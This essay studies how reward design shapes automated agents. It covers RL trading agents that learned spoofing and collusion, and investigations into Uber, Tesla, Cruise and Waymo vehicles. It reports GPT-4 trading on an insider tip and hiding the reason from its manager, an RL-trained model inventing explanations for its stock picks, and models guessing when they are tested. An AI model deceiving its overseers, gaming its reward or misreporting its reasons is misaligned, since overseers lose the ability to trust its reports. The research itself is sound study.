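Suppose a spoofer buys 1,000 shares at $10.00 and wants to sell them for more. The spoofer places bids for another 5,000 shares slightly below the best current bid, with no intention of buying them. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and raise their own bids. As the price climbs, the spoofer keeps moving the fake bids up to stay close to the best bid without being the next to trade. When somebody is willing to pay $10.05, the spoofer sells the 1,000 shares, cancels the fake bids and makes $50. But if the price suddenly falls, other traders may sell into the fake bids and leave the spoofer with 5,000 unwanted shares.

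In a pump-and-dump, the trader uses real trades, buying steadily to push the price up and then selling before it comes back down. In the classic version, the trader also spreads false good news to attract buyers. A version based on trading alone needs either trend followers, who buy because the price is rising, or a market in which buying moves the price more than selling does.

Byrd notes that the US derivatives regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one for a record $920 million.

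### An agent that learned to spoof

Byrd's simulated stock market has 1,010 background traders. Five hundred bid at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and another 500 trade when the price differs from their estimate. The other ten are fast traders who predict the next price move from the balance of buy and sell orders. Spoofing works on them because they treat every order as information.

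Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand and used its trading records to train a detector. The detector, a neural network, scores a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations from 0 to 1, where 1 means spoofing. For each action, it uses only whether the order was placed or cancelled and whether it was to buy or to sell. On records kept back for testing, it missed one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about half a million others.

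Byrd then replaced the hand-written program with a Q-learning agent. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates of the long-run reward for each action in each situation, and corrects one entry after every step. This agent could buy immediately, bid slightly below the current price, sell, cancel its orders, refresh its bids or do nothing. Its reward was realised profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange, with no term for spoofing. For comparison, Byrd trained a restricted agent that could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing, and so had no orders to cancel.

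| Trader | Mean profit per day ($) | Mean detector score | Mean daily profit of the fastest order-book trader ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest program | 517 | 0.000 | 1,985 |
| Restricted learner | 405 | 0.000 | 2,123 |
| Hand-written spoofing program | 48,627 | 0.842 | −14,827 |
| Unrestricted learner | 61,764 | 0.755 | −214,718 |
| Learner with detector-scaled reward | 19,987 | 0.072 | −10,882 |
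| Learner with detector-scaled choices | 21,871 | 0.043 | −12,070 |

The unrestricted learner's detector score is close to that of the program written to spoof. Its profit of $61,764 is for bids of 2,500 shares, while the score is an average over all the bid sizes tested. With other sizes, it made between $23,644 and $120,997 a day.

The unrestricted learner also had rare but catastrophic losses, probably when other traders filled its fake bids. The reward was risk-neutral, so large everyday profits could outweigh these losses.

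The last two rows of the table show Byrd's remedy. One version changes the reward for closing a profitable position:

new reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A profit of $1,000 with a detector score of 0.9 therefore gives the agent a reward of only $100. The other version changes how the agent chooses actions and leaves the reward unchanged. Before each step, it adds each possible action to the recent history, runs the detector on the result, and reduces the action's estimated value by the same factor. Both versions cut the detector score by about 90% or more and eliminated the catastrophic losses.

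The formula can only reduce a profit to zero, so spoofing never scores worse than doing nothing. When spoofing is much more profitable than honest trading, the detector score also has to be very close to 1 for honest trading to score higher. Suppose a trade would earn $61,764 by spoofing and $405 honestly. With a detector score of 0.99, the spoofed trade is still worth $618, and honest trading scores higher only if the detector score is above about 0.993. A separate penalty for spoofing, set higher than any possible profit from it, would avoid this weakness, but it would punish honest trades wrongly flagged as spoofing much more harshly.

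Byrd acknowledges that this guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises, and the profit figures suggest that this limit may already matter. The guided agents earned around 40 to 50 times as much as the honest ones. The fastest order-book trader made about $2,000 a day when nobody spoofed, but lost $11,000 to $12,000 a day against the guided agents, almost as much as it lost to the hand-written spoofer. Perhaps the guided agents were still misleading it, either occasionally or through sequences of orders that weren't in the detector's training data. The explanation could also be innocent, because the guided agents, unlike the restricted learner, could place genuine bids below the market price, and those also affect anyone who trades on the order book. Byrd counts as spoofing whatever the detector scores highly, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right, though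 a second detector that wasn't used in the training might.

### How much manipulation the researchers built in

Byrd's agent had to work out the sequence of actions, but the actions available to it made this easier. Its "refresh" action cancelled its unfilled bids and replaced them near the current price, which is the most fiddly step in the hand-written spoofing strategy. Other experiments give the agent either more help or less.

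*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) simulates a trader moving around a small grid in which each square stands for a level of portfolio growth and most moves give a reward of −1. A shortage of willing sellers blocks one square. The trader can make an honest purchase or a "manipulative" one, which moves the blockage out of the way. From one starting square, manipulation lets the trader reach the target in two moves instead of four. The best policy sometimes includes manipulation, as expected in a model built on the assumption that manipulation works.

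When the researchers raised the cost of every manipulative action to 4.53, only honest actions were optimal. Making manipulation work only half the time, or one time in ten, didn't eliminate it. The added cost works like the penalty for running a red light. In the model, however, the cost applies every time, and a fine that offenders usually escape would have to be much larger to have the same effect.

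According to Tsaknaki and colleagues, Mizuta's 2020 experiment used a genetic algorithm, which tries many strategies, keeps the best and recombines them. The algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump strategy in an artificial market, although nobody had included that strategy among its options. The market did contain trend followers, who could be lured into buying.

Tsaknaki and colleagues let their agent choose only how much to buy or sell at each of 21 steps. It had no manipulative action available and no one to mislead, so any profit had to come from the way their market turns orders into price changes.

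Suppose an order for one share moves the price by 1 cent, and an order for two shares moves it by only 1.4 cents, the square root of two. The trader also gets a worse price on each share, by half a cent times the number of shares in the order. A trader buys four shares, one at a time. The price before each purchase is 0, 1, 2 and 3 cents above where it started, so with the extra half cent per share, the four shares cost 8 cents more in total than they would have at the starting price. The price is now up by 4 cents. The trader sells two shares at 3 cents above the starting price, which pushes the price down to 2.6 cents above it, and then sells the last two at 1.6 cents above it. The sales bring in 9.2 cents more than they would have at the starting price, for a profit of 1.2 cents. If a two-share order moved the price by 2 cents, the last two shares would sell at only 1 cent above the starting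 price, and the profit would be exactly zero.

In the experiment's market, an order ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as much, which is a much slower increase than a square root would give. Many studies of real trades have found that the immediate effect on the price does grow more slowly than the size of the trade. The experiment also assumes that this effect is permanent.

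The researchers tested the trained agent 1,000 times at each of three levels of volatility. At the two lower levels, 0.002 and 0.003, it made a small but statistically significant average profit of about 0.0005 per run, in the model's price units. The highest level, 0.0168, was the only realistic one, based on the volatility of Microsoft shares in April 2018. At that level, the agent's average profit was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the test did not show that manipulation was profitable under realistic volatility.

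The noise didn't necessarily stop the agent from learning. The spread of its profits was about 2.6 times the volatility at all three levels, which suggests it traded much the same way each time. If its true average profit at the highest level was also 0.0005, it would have taken nearly 30,000 test runs to distinguish that from zero. The researchers assume a run lasts 0.39 of a trading day, so this amounts to about 45 years of trading in one stock.

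A bigger problem with calling this a discovery is that the reward function, as the paper prints it, adds the price times the quantity to the reward when the agent buys, although buying costs money. The agent therefore scores well for buying at any step, and it has to sell everything at the last step because it must finish with no shares. Tsaknaki and colleagues themselves attribute the agent's preference for buying first to the form of this reward. When they reversed the sign of the price term, the agent sold first and bought back at the end.

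Either way, the agent trades slowly in one direction and then unwinds in a single step, which makes a profit on average in this market as long as the orders are small. The agent might therefore have learned a manipulative pattern without learning anything about its own effect on the price. There is some evidence against this, because it learned to keep its orders small, which the reward for a single purchase would not have taught it. A simple test would be to train the same agent in a market where the price effect is proportional to order size and no such scheme can be profitable. If it still bought for 20 steps and sold in the last one, the pattern would have little to do with manipulation.

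### Collusion without communication

Each experiment so far has one learner. When there are several, the profit-only reward also leaves out the harm they do by not competing with each other.

Suppose two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110. Each share either one buys raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If each buys the amount that maximizes their own profit given what the other buys, they buy 3.33 shares each and earn about $11.10 each. If each bought only 2.5 shares, they would earn $12.50 each. But then either one could earn $14.06 by buying 3.75 shares, which would cut the other's profit to $9.38. Because of this temptation, economists usually expect collusion to require an agreement, or at least some communication.

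In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the speculators in a similar but richer market with Q-learning agents. Each agent saw only the last price and the asset's previous and current values, and its reward was its own profit. The market also contained noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who ignore news about the asset and buy more when the price is low. The agents couldn't communicate, but in a wide range of conditions they traded less aggressively and earned more than they would have under competition.

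When there is little noise, the agents learn something like a truce, in which they all hold back and punish any agent that doesn't. Early in training, they act mostly at random, and aggressive trading looks best against such opponents. As their behavior becomes less random, they all trade aggressively, prices move sharply with the news and everyone's profits fall. Through occasional random experiments, they then learn that holding back is more profitable after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Once they all hold back after such periods, prices keep moving moderately, so they continue to hold back. If the price does jump, they all return to aggressive trading for a while. This punishes any agent that breaks the truce, because its aggressive trading causes the price to jump.

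When there is a lot of noise, the agents can't infer enough from the price about what the others did, and this mechanism stops working. A learning error takes its place. An aggressive strategy has widely varying results, so sooner or later it has a run of bad luck. The agent's estimate of it then drops below the alternatives, and the agent stops using it. The estimate never recovers because there are no new results to correct it. Good luck doesn't have the opposite effect, because the agent keeps using a lucky strategy and the luck averages out. All the agents therefore drift towards cautious trading. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

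In the second mechanism, the learners behave as if they disliked risk, even though the reward has no risk term. An earlier version of the paper by Dou and colleagues explicitly compares this behavior to risk aversion. It is an unreliable safeguard, however, because it results from poor learning. Agents that forgot old results faster were more cautious, and a better algorithm would probably learn that aggressive trading is more profitable.

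Dou and colleagues doubt that any firm would introduce a better algorithm, since its rivals would follow and everyone's profits would shrink. This seems to overestimate the firms' patience, because the first firm to upgrade would profit until the others caught up. The same reasoning would also predict that trading firms never compete on technology.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion" because it means having a secret agreement, and according to the Wharton paper's abstract there is no agreement, communication or intent. This objection is strong for the high-noise case, because each agent is failing to find its best strategy and would fail in the same way if the others weren't learning. It is weaker for the low-noise case, where each agent holds back because of how the others will react, which economists call tacit collusion.

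Antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, so Dou and colleagues expect that this behaviour mostly falls outside current law. A designer who added a penalty to the reward for every legal violation might therefore still get agents that collude.

A follow-up study by the same three researchers, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), gives the agents a planning module that predicts how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. The market now includes investors who buy when prices rise. When there are enough of these investors, the agents learn to inflate a bubble together and then coordinate their selling, again without communicating.

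This is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each agent has an incentive to abandon the plan, and if no bubble forms, the others can do little to punish any agent that held back. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein compares the planning agents with simpler ones and finds that the simpler ones don't behave this way. As with the merging cars, the more capable system does more damage under the same reward.

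### Do the results carry over to real markets?

Goldstein makes the bold claim that results from these experiments are quite credible as a guide to real financial markets. Researchers worry that results from human experiments may not hold outside the laboratory, because people may behave differently there than in ordinary life. Goldstein argues that such worries are "unlikely to arise" with AI agents, because the agents don't know the difference between the laboratory and the field.

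A Q-learning agent won't behave better because someone is watching, but it may still behave differently in a simulation than in a real market. Its behaviour depends on which actions are profitable in the market it trains in, and a simulated market can differ from a real one in the features that make those actions profitable.

The results of these experiments depend heavily on the market conditions simulated. In Goldstein's chart, the agents collude when noise is low and when it is high, but not in between, so applying the result to a real market requires knowing how noisy that market is by the model's measure. In the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues, manipulation showed a reliable profit only when volatility was less than a fifth of the level they had estimated from real shares. Byrd's agent made its money mainly from ten fast traders that follow a fixed rule and never learn from their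 losses. A real firm losing $200,000 a day to fake bids would surely change its program soon.

The agents are also unusually alike. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues gave all the speculators the same algorithm with the same settings, and deliberately kept the information each agent could use to a minimum. They say that identical algorithms make collusion easier but aren't strictly necessary, and that real firms may build on similar underlying models. They describe the study as "qualitative and intended as a proof-of-concept demonstration", a much more modest claim than Goldstein's.

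Still, Goldstein is right that the alternatives to simulation are poor. Theory can't yet handle large numbers of interacting learners, and there is no public data on which traders use which algorithms, or whether any use learners of this kind. As with driving, simulation can show that a behaviour is possible and how it arises, but the rates and dollar figures it produces aren't forecasts.

Goldstein's premise also fits some AI agents better than others. A language model can guess from its instructions whether it is being tested, which an agent that uses a table of estimated rewards can't do.

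### A correct reward that wasn't enough

A trading agent may not always do what its reward favours. Wong and Campajola (2026) tested this in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, using a problem with a known exact solution. Their agent plays a broker who takes orders from clients and has to decide how fast to offset them in the open market. Trading fast is expensive, but trading slowly leaves the broker exposed to price changes. A formula gives the best action in every situation.

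Wong and Campajola derived the reward from the broker's true objective, including a penalty for shares left over at the end, and checked that the two agree, so the reward isn't missing anything relevant. They then trained the agent with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that makes small adjustments to a neural network, for four million steps in each of five runs.

A simple network came close to the best strategy when only the informed client traded, but it failed badly when other clients' orders also arrived at random. In the second case, the best strategy has an average payoff of 0.13, whereas the simple network averaged −7.06 and a network with memory averaged −39.19. If an agent lost money like this on a real trading desk, its reward would look badly designed.

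The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The simple network could represent the right strategy, since it learned a good approximation when they trained it directly on the correct actions. The problem more likely lies in the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward. Its estimates distinguished good situations from bad ones, but when the researchers compared its estimates for two nearby actions in the same situation, the better action scored higher only 51.7% of the time, which is about chance.

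Adding hints to the reward didn't reliably help either, even though Wong and Campajola calculated the hints from the exact solution and used a kind of shaping that can't change which policy is best. Multiplying the whole reward by 100 made the result worse in every run, and the average payoff fell from about −6 to −35, even though scaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. So a large penalty added to a trading reward may correctly express what the firm wants and still make the learning fail.

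The study covers one algorithm and one game, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Comparing returns, as Knox and colleagues suggest, would identify this failure, because the best strategy scores far higher than the learned one.

### Language models with a profit goal

A language model can trade without a reward function, because its user can tell it to make money. A reward function shapes a policy during training, whereas a prompt is text that the model reads after training. Nothing computes a score from the prompt or adjusts the model to raise one. The model may still respect the law when the prompt doesn't mention it, if earlier training taught it to. Including a rule in the prompt doesn't attach a fixed penalty to breaking it.

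In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a stock trader for a simulated firm. Under pressure to perform, it received an insider tip and traded on it, although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It then hid the real reason for the trade in its report to its manager. This differs from the failures in Byrd's market, where the relevant rule had been left out.

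In *Chat Bankman-Fried* (2024), Biancotti and colleagues asked a range of models to play the head of a financial firm who could misuse customers' money to pay the firm's debts. The models differed widely in their willingness to do so. Changing the expected profit or the regulation shifted their choices in the directions that economic theory predicts. A model's response to a profit goal therefore depends on the model and the rest of the prompt, so neither study is much of a guide to how today's models would behave.

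Language models can also be trained on profit, and the older problem then recurs. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to read a day's financial news and pick Chinese stocks. In one version, the reward measured only how far the chosen stocks beat the market index over the next ten days, after trading costs. On later Chinese data, this model's portfolio gained 37.6%, versus 32.6% for the same model without this training.

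However, the model's explanations for its choices got worse. A second language model scored how well each explanation matched the news and the final decision, and the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44. The rate of made-up claims rose from 2% to 23%. Sun and colleagues think the model had memorised which stocks did well during the training period and was inventing reasons for its choices afterwards. The results on US stocks fit this interpretation, since the trained model gained 12.6% there and the untrained one 16.9%. But the test covered only four months, and the untrained model's results varied by about four percentage points between runs, so the difference in returns is less convincing than the change in the explanations.

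The researchers then added the explanation score to the reward. In their preferred version, the score rose to 0.97 and made-up claims almost disappeared, while the gain on Chinese stocks stayed at 37.8%. A high score is expected, because the training now rewarded it directly. On US stocks this version gained 15.3%, which beat training on profit alone but did not beat the untrained model. None of the rewards had a term for risk, and on Chinese stocks the largest fall from a peak was somewhat deeper for every trained version than for the untrained model.

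Multiplying the market return by the explanation score reduces the reward for a poorly explained profit, but it also reduces the penalty for a poorly explained loss. A 10% loss scores −10 with a perfect explanation and 0 with a worthless one. The model trained this way did give worse explanations when it lost money, with an average score of 0.58 on losing choices and 0.71 on profitable ones. Sun and colleagues fixed this by making a poor explanation increase the penalty for a loss, so that a 10% loss with a worthless explanation scores −20. Byrd's formula avoids the problem by scaling only the profitable trades.

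## Crash investigations and recalls of automated vehicles

In a simulation, researchers know the reward function because they wrote it. After a crash on a real road, investigators have sensor logs, video and whatever the company tells them about its design. They can usually work out what the car did, and sometimes what it detected, but the objective behind its decision is mostly a matter of inference. Three grades help to keep the evidence and the inference apart:

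- Omission documented: an agency or the company has described a design that ignored a danger or a rule, or ranked it too low, and this design produced the behaviour.
- Omission plausible: a missing or underweighted term would explain the behaviour, but so would something else that nobody has ruled out.
- Other cause: the evidence points to a fault in perception, prediction, mapping or ordinary software.

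Each grade applies to a single behaviour, because one crash can involve several faults. Even the top grade concerns a design rather than a reward or cost function. The official documents describe rules, priorities and subsystems but omit that function.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car running the company's own driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her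 phone, and attributes several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture.

The car's sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Over the four seconds after detection, it switched back and forth several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions at each switch, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane.

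The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, contains the sentence "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". This describes a fault in prediction rather than a missing penalty. The software assigned likely goals to other road users, and crossing away from a crosswalk was not a goal it could assign. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. A car with this fault could hit someone despite an enormous penalty for doing so, because it would predict the wrong position for them. The grade for this part is "other cause", though Uber could have foreseen the problem, since its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to expect jaywalkers.

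Uber's software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not if it would merely make the crash less severe. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

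The grade for this case is "omission documented". The design placed no value on reducing impact speed, which strongly affects whether a pedestrian survives. The braking limits mattered as well as the delay. With increases in braking limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and it had only 1.2. A rough calculation from the speeds in the NTSB's timeline suggests that braking at once within those limits would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. With Uber's later limit of 20 metres per second cubed and the same maximum braking, it would have been in the low twenties.

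Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, a summary of the NTSB's early findings, gives the aim as reducing "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The worry was reasonable, given that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and another vehicle hit them from behind in 25 of these, though the NTSB doesn't link those crashes to the braking design. Uber also relied on the operator for emergency braking. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may make technical sense in a system under development, but concluded that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable made testing on public roads more dangerous.

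Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also dropped the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms at its new test speeds of up to 25 mph.

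Uber replayed the sensor data through a later version of its software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This is Uber's own simulation, but if it is right, perception and prediction mattered more in this crash than the braking rule, because a car that recognised her in time would have avoided the emergency.

### Tesla's rolling stops

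Tesla's rolling-stop feature is the clearest documented case because the company described the design itself, so nobody had to reconstruct it from a crash. Tesla introduced the feature in October 2020 and decided on a recall in January 2022, after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature.

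Drivers had to enable the feature in their settings. Apart from the type of junction, the other conditions for rolling through all concerned the chance or severity of a crash, such as a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road entering the junction. When the software rated that risk as low, it gave no separate weight to the legal duty to stop. This is a missing penalty caused by too narrow a trigger, in this case one the engineers chose. The self-play cars in the Tartu experiment ended up with similar behaviour without anyone intending it.

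In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Fortune (2023) reported that NHTSA's examples of unsafe behaviour included driving straight from turn-only lanes and not stopping completely, and that the system didn't always follow speed limits. Tesla had disabled the rolling-stop feature a year earlier, so the incomplete stops presumably had another cause. Without more detail, the grade for this case is "omission plausible".

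### The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her as well and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, which part of the car had made contact and how severe the collision seemed. In this case, the software misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. Carrier Management (2024) summarises an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the software failed to detect where the woman was and got both the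 point of impact and the car's own position wrong. These are all errors of fact, so the grade for the dragging is "other cause".

The weights may still have been wrong. Cruise says the manoeuvre is meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". Suppose the penalty is 1 for blocking a lane until a remote worker has checked the video, and 100,000 for dragging a person. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 100,000. This car had just made an emergency stop for something that might have been a person, so the chance was far higher than that. Either the software treated its side-impact classification as certain, or the design gave far too little weight to the harm of dragging someone. The first seems more likely, but Cruise entered only "NR" (not reported) in the form's field for the cause.

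Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, used Exponent's report to build a timeline of the crash in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). It shows that the car began to pull over about a twentieth of a second after it stopped, so the remote staff had no time to assess the situation. The car might have dragged the woman as far as 100 feet if its software hadn't reacted to a slipping wheel. Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again after such a collision.

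An earlier event in the timeline fits a missing penalty term better than the dragging does. The woman, who was crossing against the signal, first spent 2.6 seconds walking through the Cruise car's lane. The car accelerated the whole time, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, as she left the lane more than five seconds before the car reached the crosswalk area. The other driver hit her in the next lane, where oncoming traffic had blocked her way.

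The car's information about the pedestrian's path through its lane was correct, yet it accelerated towards her while she was in the crosswalk. A cost function that counted only collisions and delay would favour accelerating in this situation. The Tartu cars behaved similarly, usually passing behind a walking pedestrian instead of stopping. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take any other action necessary for the pedestrian's safety. Koopman calls the acceleration a potential violation, but this is arguable because the law allows "other action" as an alternative to slowing down. The case is graded "omission plausible". NHTSA had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks.

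An earlier Cruise recall is easier to grade. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes software that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles. No change to the collision penalty would have fixed the prediction error, so the recall's grade is "other cause."

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving under investigation

Full Self-Driving (FSD) controls a Tesla's steering, speed and route through traffic while a human driver supervises. NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations on October 7, 2025. The opening document, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and 58 reports, which include 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths.

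The two most common allegations are that cars ran red lights and entered lanes for oncoming traffic. The red-light evidence consists of 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports that Tesla had to file under a standing federal order. Four of those six crashes injured someone.

In at least some of the red-light incidents, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven on. The car had presumably detected the light, so the penalty for running it may have been large enough to justify a short wait but not a long one. Alternatively, the car may have responded to a green light meant for another lane. Several of the incidents happened at a single junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action. A missing penalty should cause trouble at junctions in general, so a cluster at one junction suggests a problem with the layout of the lights or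 an error in the map. The grade for the investigation as a whole is "omission plausible", but for Joppa another cause is more likely.

If nothing made FSD stop at red lights, a fleet this large would surely have produced far more than 58 reports, even allowing for drivers who intervened or never complained. Any gap in the objective must therefore be one that rarely changes what the car does.

By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports in its investigation of Tesla. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, the agency asked for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla had to report how the system perceived the signals and signs, whether that perception was correct, and, separately, what the system planned to do. If a log shows that the system correctly detected a red light and planned to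 drive through it, perception wasn't at fault. NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed the investigation since.

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns FSD in poor visibility. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, NHTSA had reports of nine incidents, one of them fatal, when it moved the case to the stage required before it can seek a recall. The agency suspects a different cause in this case, that the system may fail to detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it.

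Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Tesla ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and that Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on. The headline refers to "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot" without specifying which of the two was in use. The difference matters because a more basic mode may have had no function for stop signs.

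In the newest case, which is only an allegation, NHTSA opened a file on October 9, 2026, on a petition claiming that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and four incidents, with no crashes. The petitioner's evidence is three video links. Based on the 120-day limit in federal rules, Lambert (2026) calculates in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027, to grant or deny the petition.

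If Tesla's robotaxis did speed in school zones, as alleged, the cause could be a weak speeding penalty like those in published driving rewards. The cars could also have misread the sign or misjudged whether the lower limit applied at the time. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) links to a report that a Belgian safety group found Tesla's supervised driving system often misreads speed limits. If the robotaxis also misread them, they could speed past a school even with a very large penalty for speeding.

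### Waymo's school buses

Waymo's school-bus recall belongs in the top grade, even though a prediction error triggered the problem. Waymo's repair changed the priority the software gave to staying stopped relative to getting out of the bus's way, so the company has in effect documented that the school-bus rule ranked too low.

The recall covered 3,067 cars. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of buses, and that all the cars had the new software by November 17, 2025. Waymo traced the problem to software released from August 20 until the corrected version of November 5. It stressed that none of the cars had hit anyone and that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions worked fully as the cars passed the buses.

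Drivers have to stop for a school bus even when they can't see any children, because a child may run out from behind it. A system that drives on whenever its sensors detect nobody replaces the rule with its own estimate of the danger, as Tesla's rolling-stop feature did at stop signs.

The update may not have solved the whole problem. The NTSB is investigating an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after every car had the new software, along with similar incidents involving the city's school buses. Waymo's explanation may have been incomplete, or the January incident may have had a different cause. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it published its notice.

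Waymo's 2026 recalls over flooded lanes and freeway construction zones are harder to grade. In the flooding case, the software may have given too little weight to the danger, or it may have underestimated the depth of the water it had detected. For the construction zones, Waymo gave two possible causes, only one of which is a wrong priority. Both recalls are graded "omission plausible".

### Why incident records rarely prove a missing penalty

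The most direct evidence would be the system's objective. Investigators could use it to run the comparison of returns that Knox and colleagues proposed, but companies keep the objective private. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for the planned response in each crash, but the details it lists for the timelines do not include the scores of the options that the system rejected.

Even if a log showed that a car detected a red light and planned to drive through it, the behaviour could have two explanations. The objective may lack a strong enough penalty, or the planner may have learned the behaviour from people. Human drivers roll through stop signs and speed near schools, and a network trained to imitate recordings of them can pick up those habits without maximising any reward. To tell which explanation is right, investigators would need to know how the company trained the planner and what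 data it used.

A successful repair also doesn't show whether a missing penalty caused a fault. If a company adds a large penalty for rolling through stop signs and the behaviour disappears, the penalty may have been missing before, or the planner may have copied the habit from people and the new penalty was large enough to override it.

Incident records are also a biased sample. A crash leads to a police report and perhaps an investigation, but a car that rolls through a stop sign on an empty road harms no one and may have no witness. Yet theory and simulation both suggest that a missing rule penalty is most likely to show on empty roads. Tesla's rolling-stop feature was on public roads for 15 months before the recall decision. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) on Waymo lists media reports as what prompted the school-bus investigation, so violations that make striking video are probably over-represented.

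Investigators also depend on companies for much of the evidence. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with officials after the San Francisco crash in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the next day. Cruise's staff did not point it out in those meetings. They relied on a video to show it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging by playing the video. Even so, if a regulator can miss a car dragging a person, it has little chance of noticing a badly chosen reward weight that nobody mentions.

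### Waymo's safety record

A missing rule penalty doesn't necessarily make a car more dangerous than a human driver. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said that its cars have "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", a reduction of about 92%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If the figure is roughly right, the fleet that repeatedly broke the law around school buses was also much safer for pedestrians than human drivers.

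This is strong evidence that Waymo's software gives weight to not hitting people, but it is little evidence that the software follows traffic rules. None of the school-bus passes in the recall ended in a collision, so they did not affect the injury rate. A fleet could repeatedly pass stopped school buses, putting children at risk, without raising its injury rate until it hit someone.

The result also depends on which human drivers Waymo uses for comparison. If its cars drive on easier streets or in better weather than those drivers, the figure overstates how safe the cars are relative to humans. Unreported crashes have the opposite effect, because human drivers don't report every minor collision, while companies with driverless cars have to report theirs under the federal order. An outside researcher would want to match the roads, times and definitions of injury before relying on the exact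 number.

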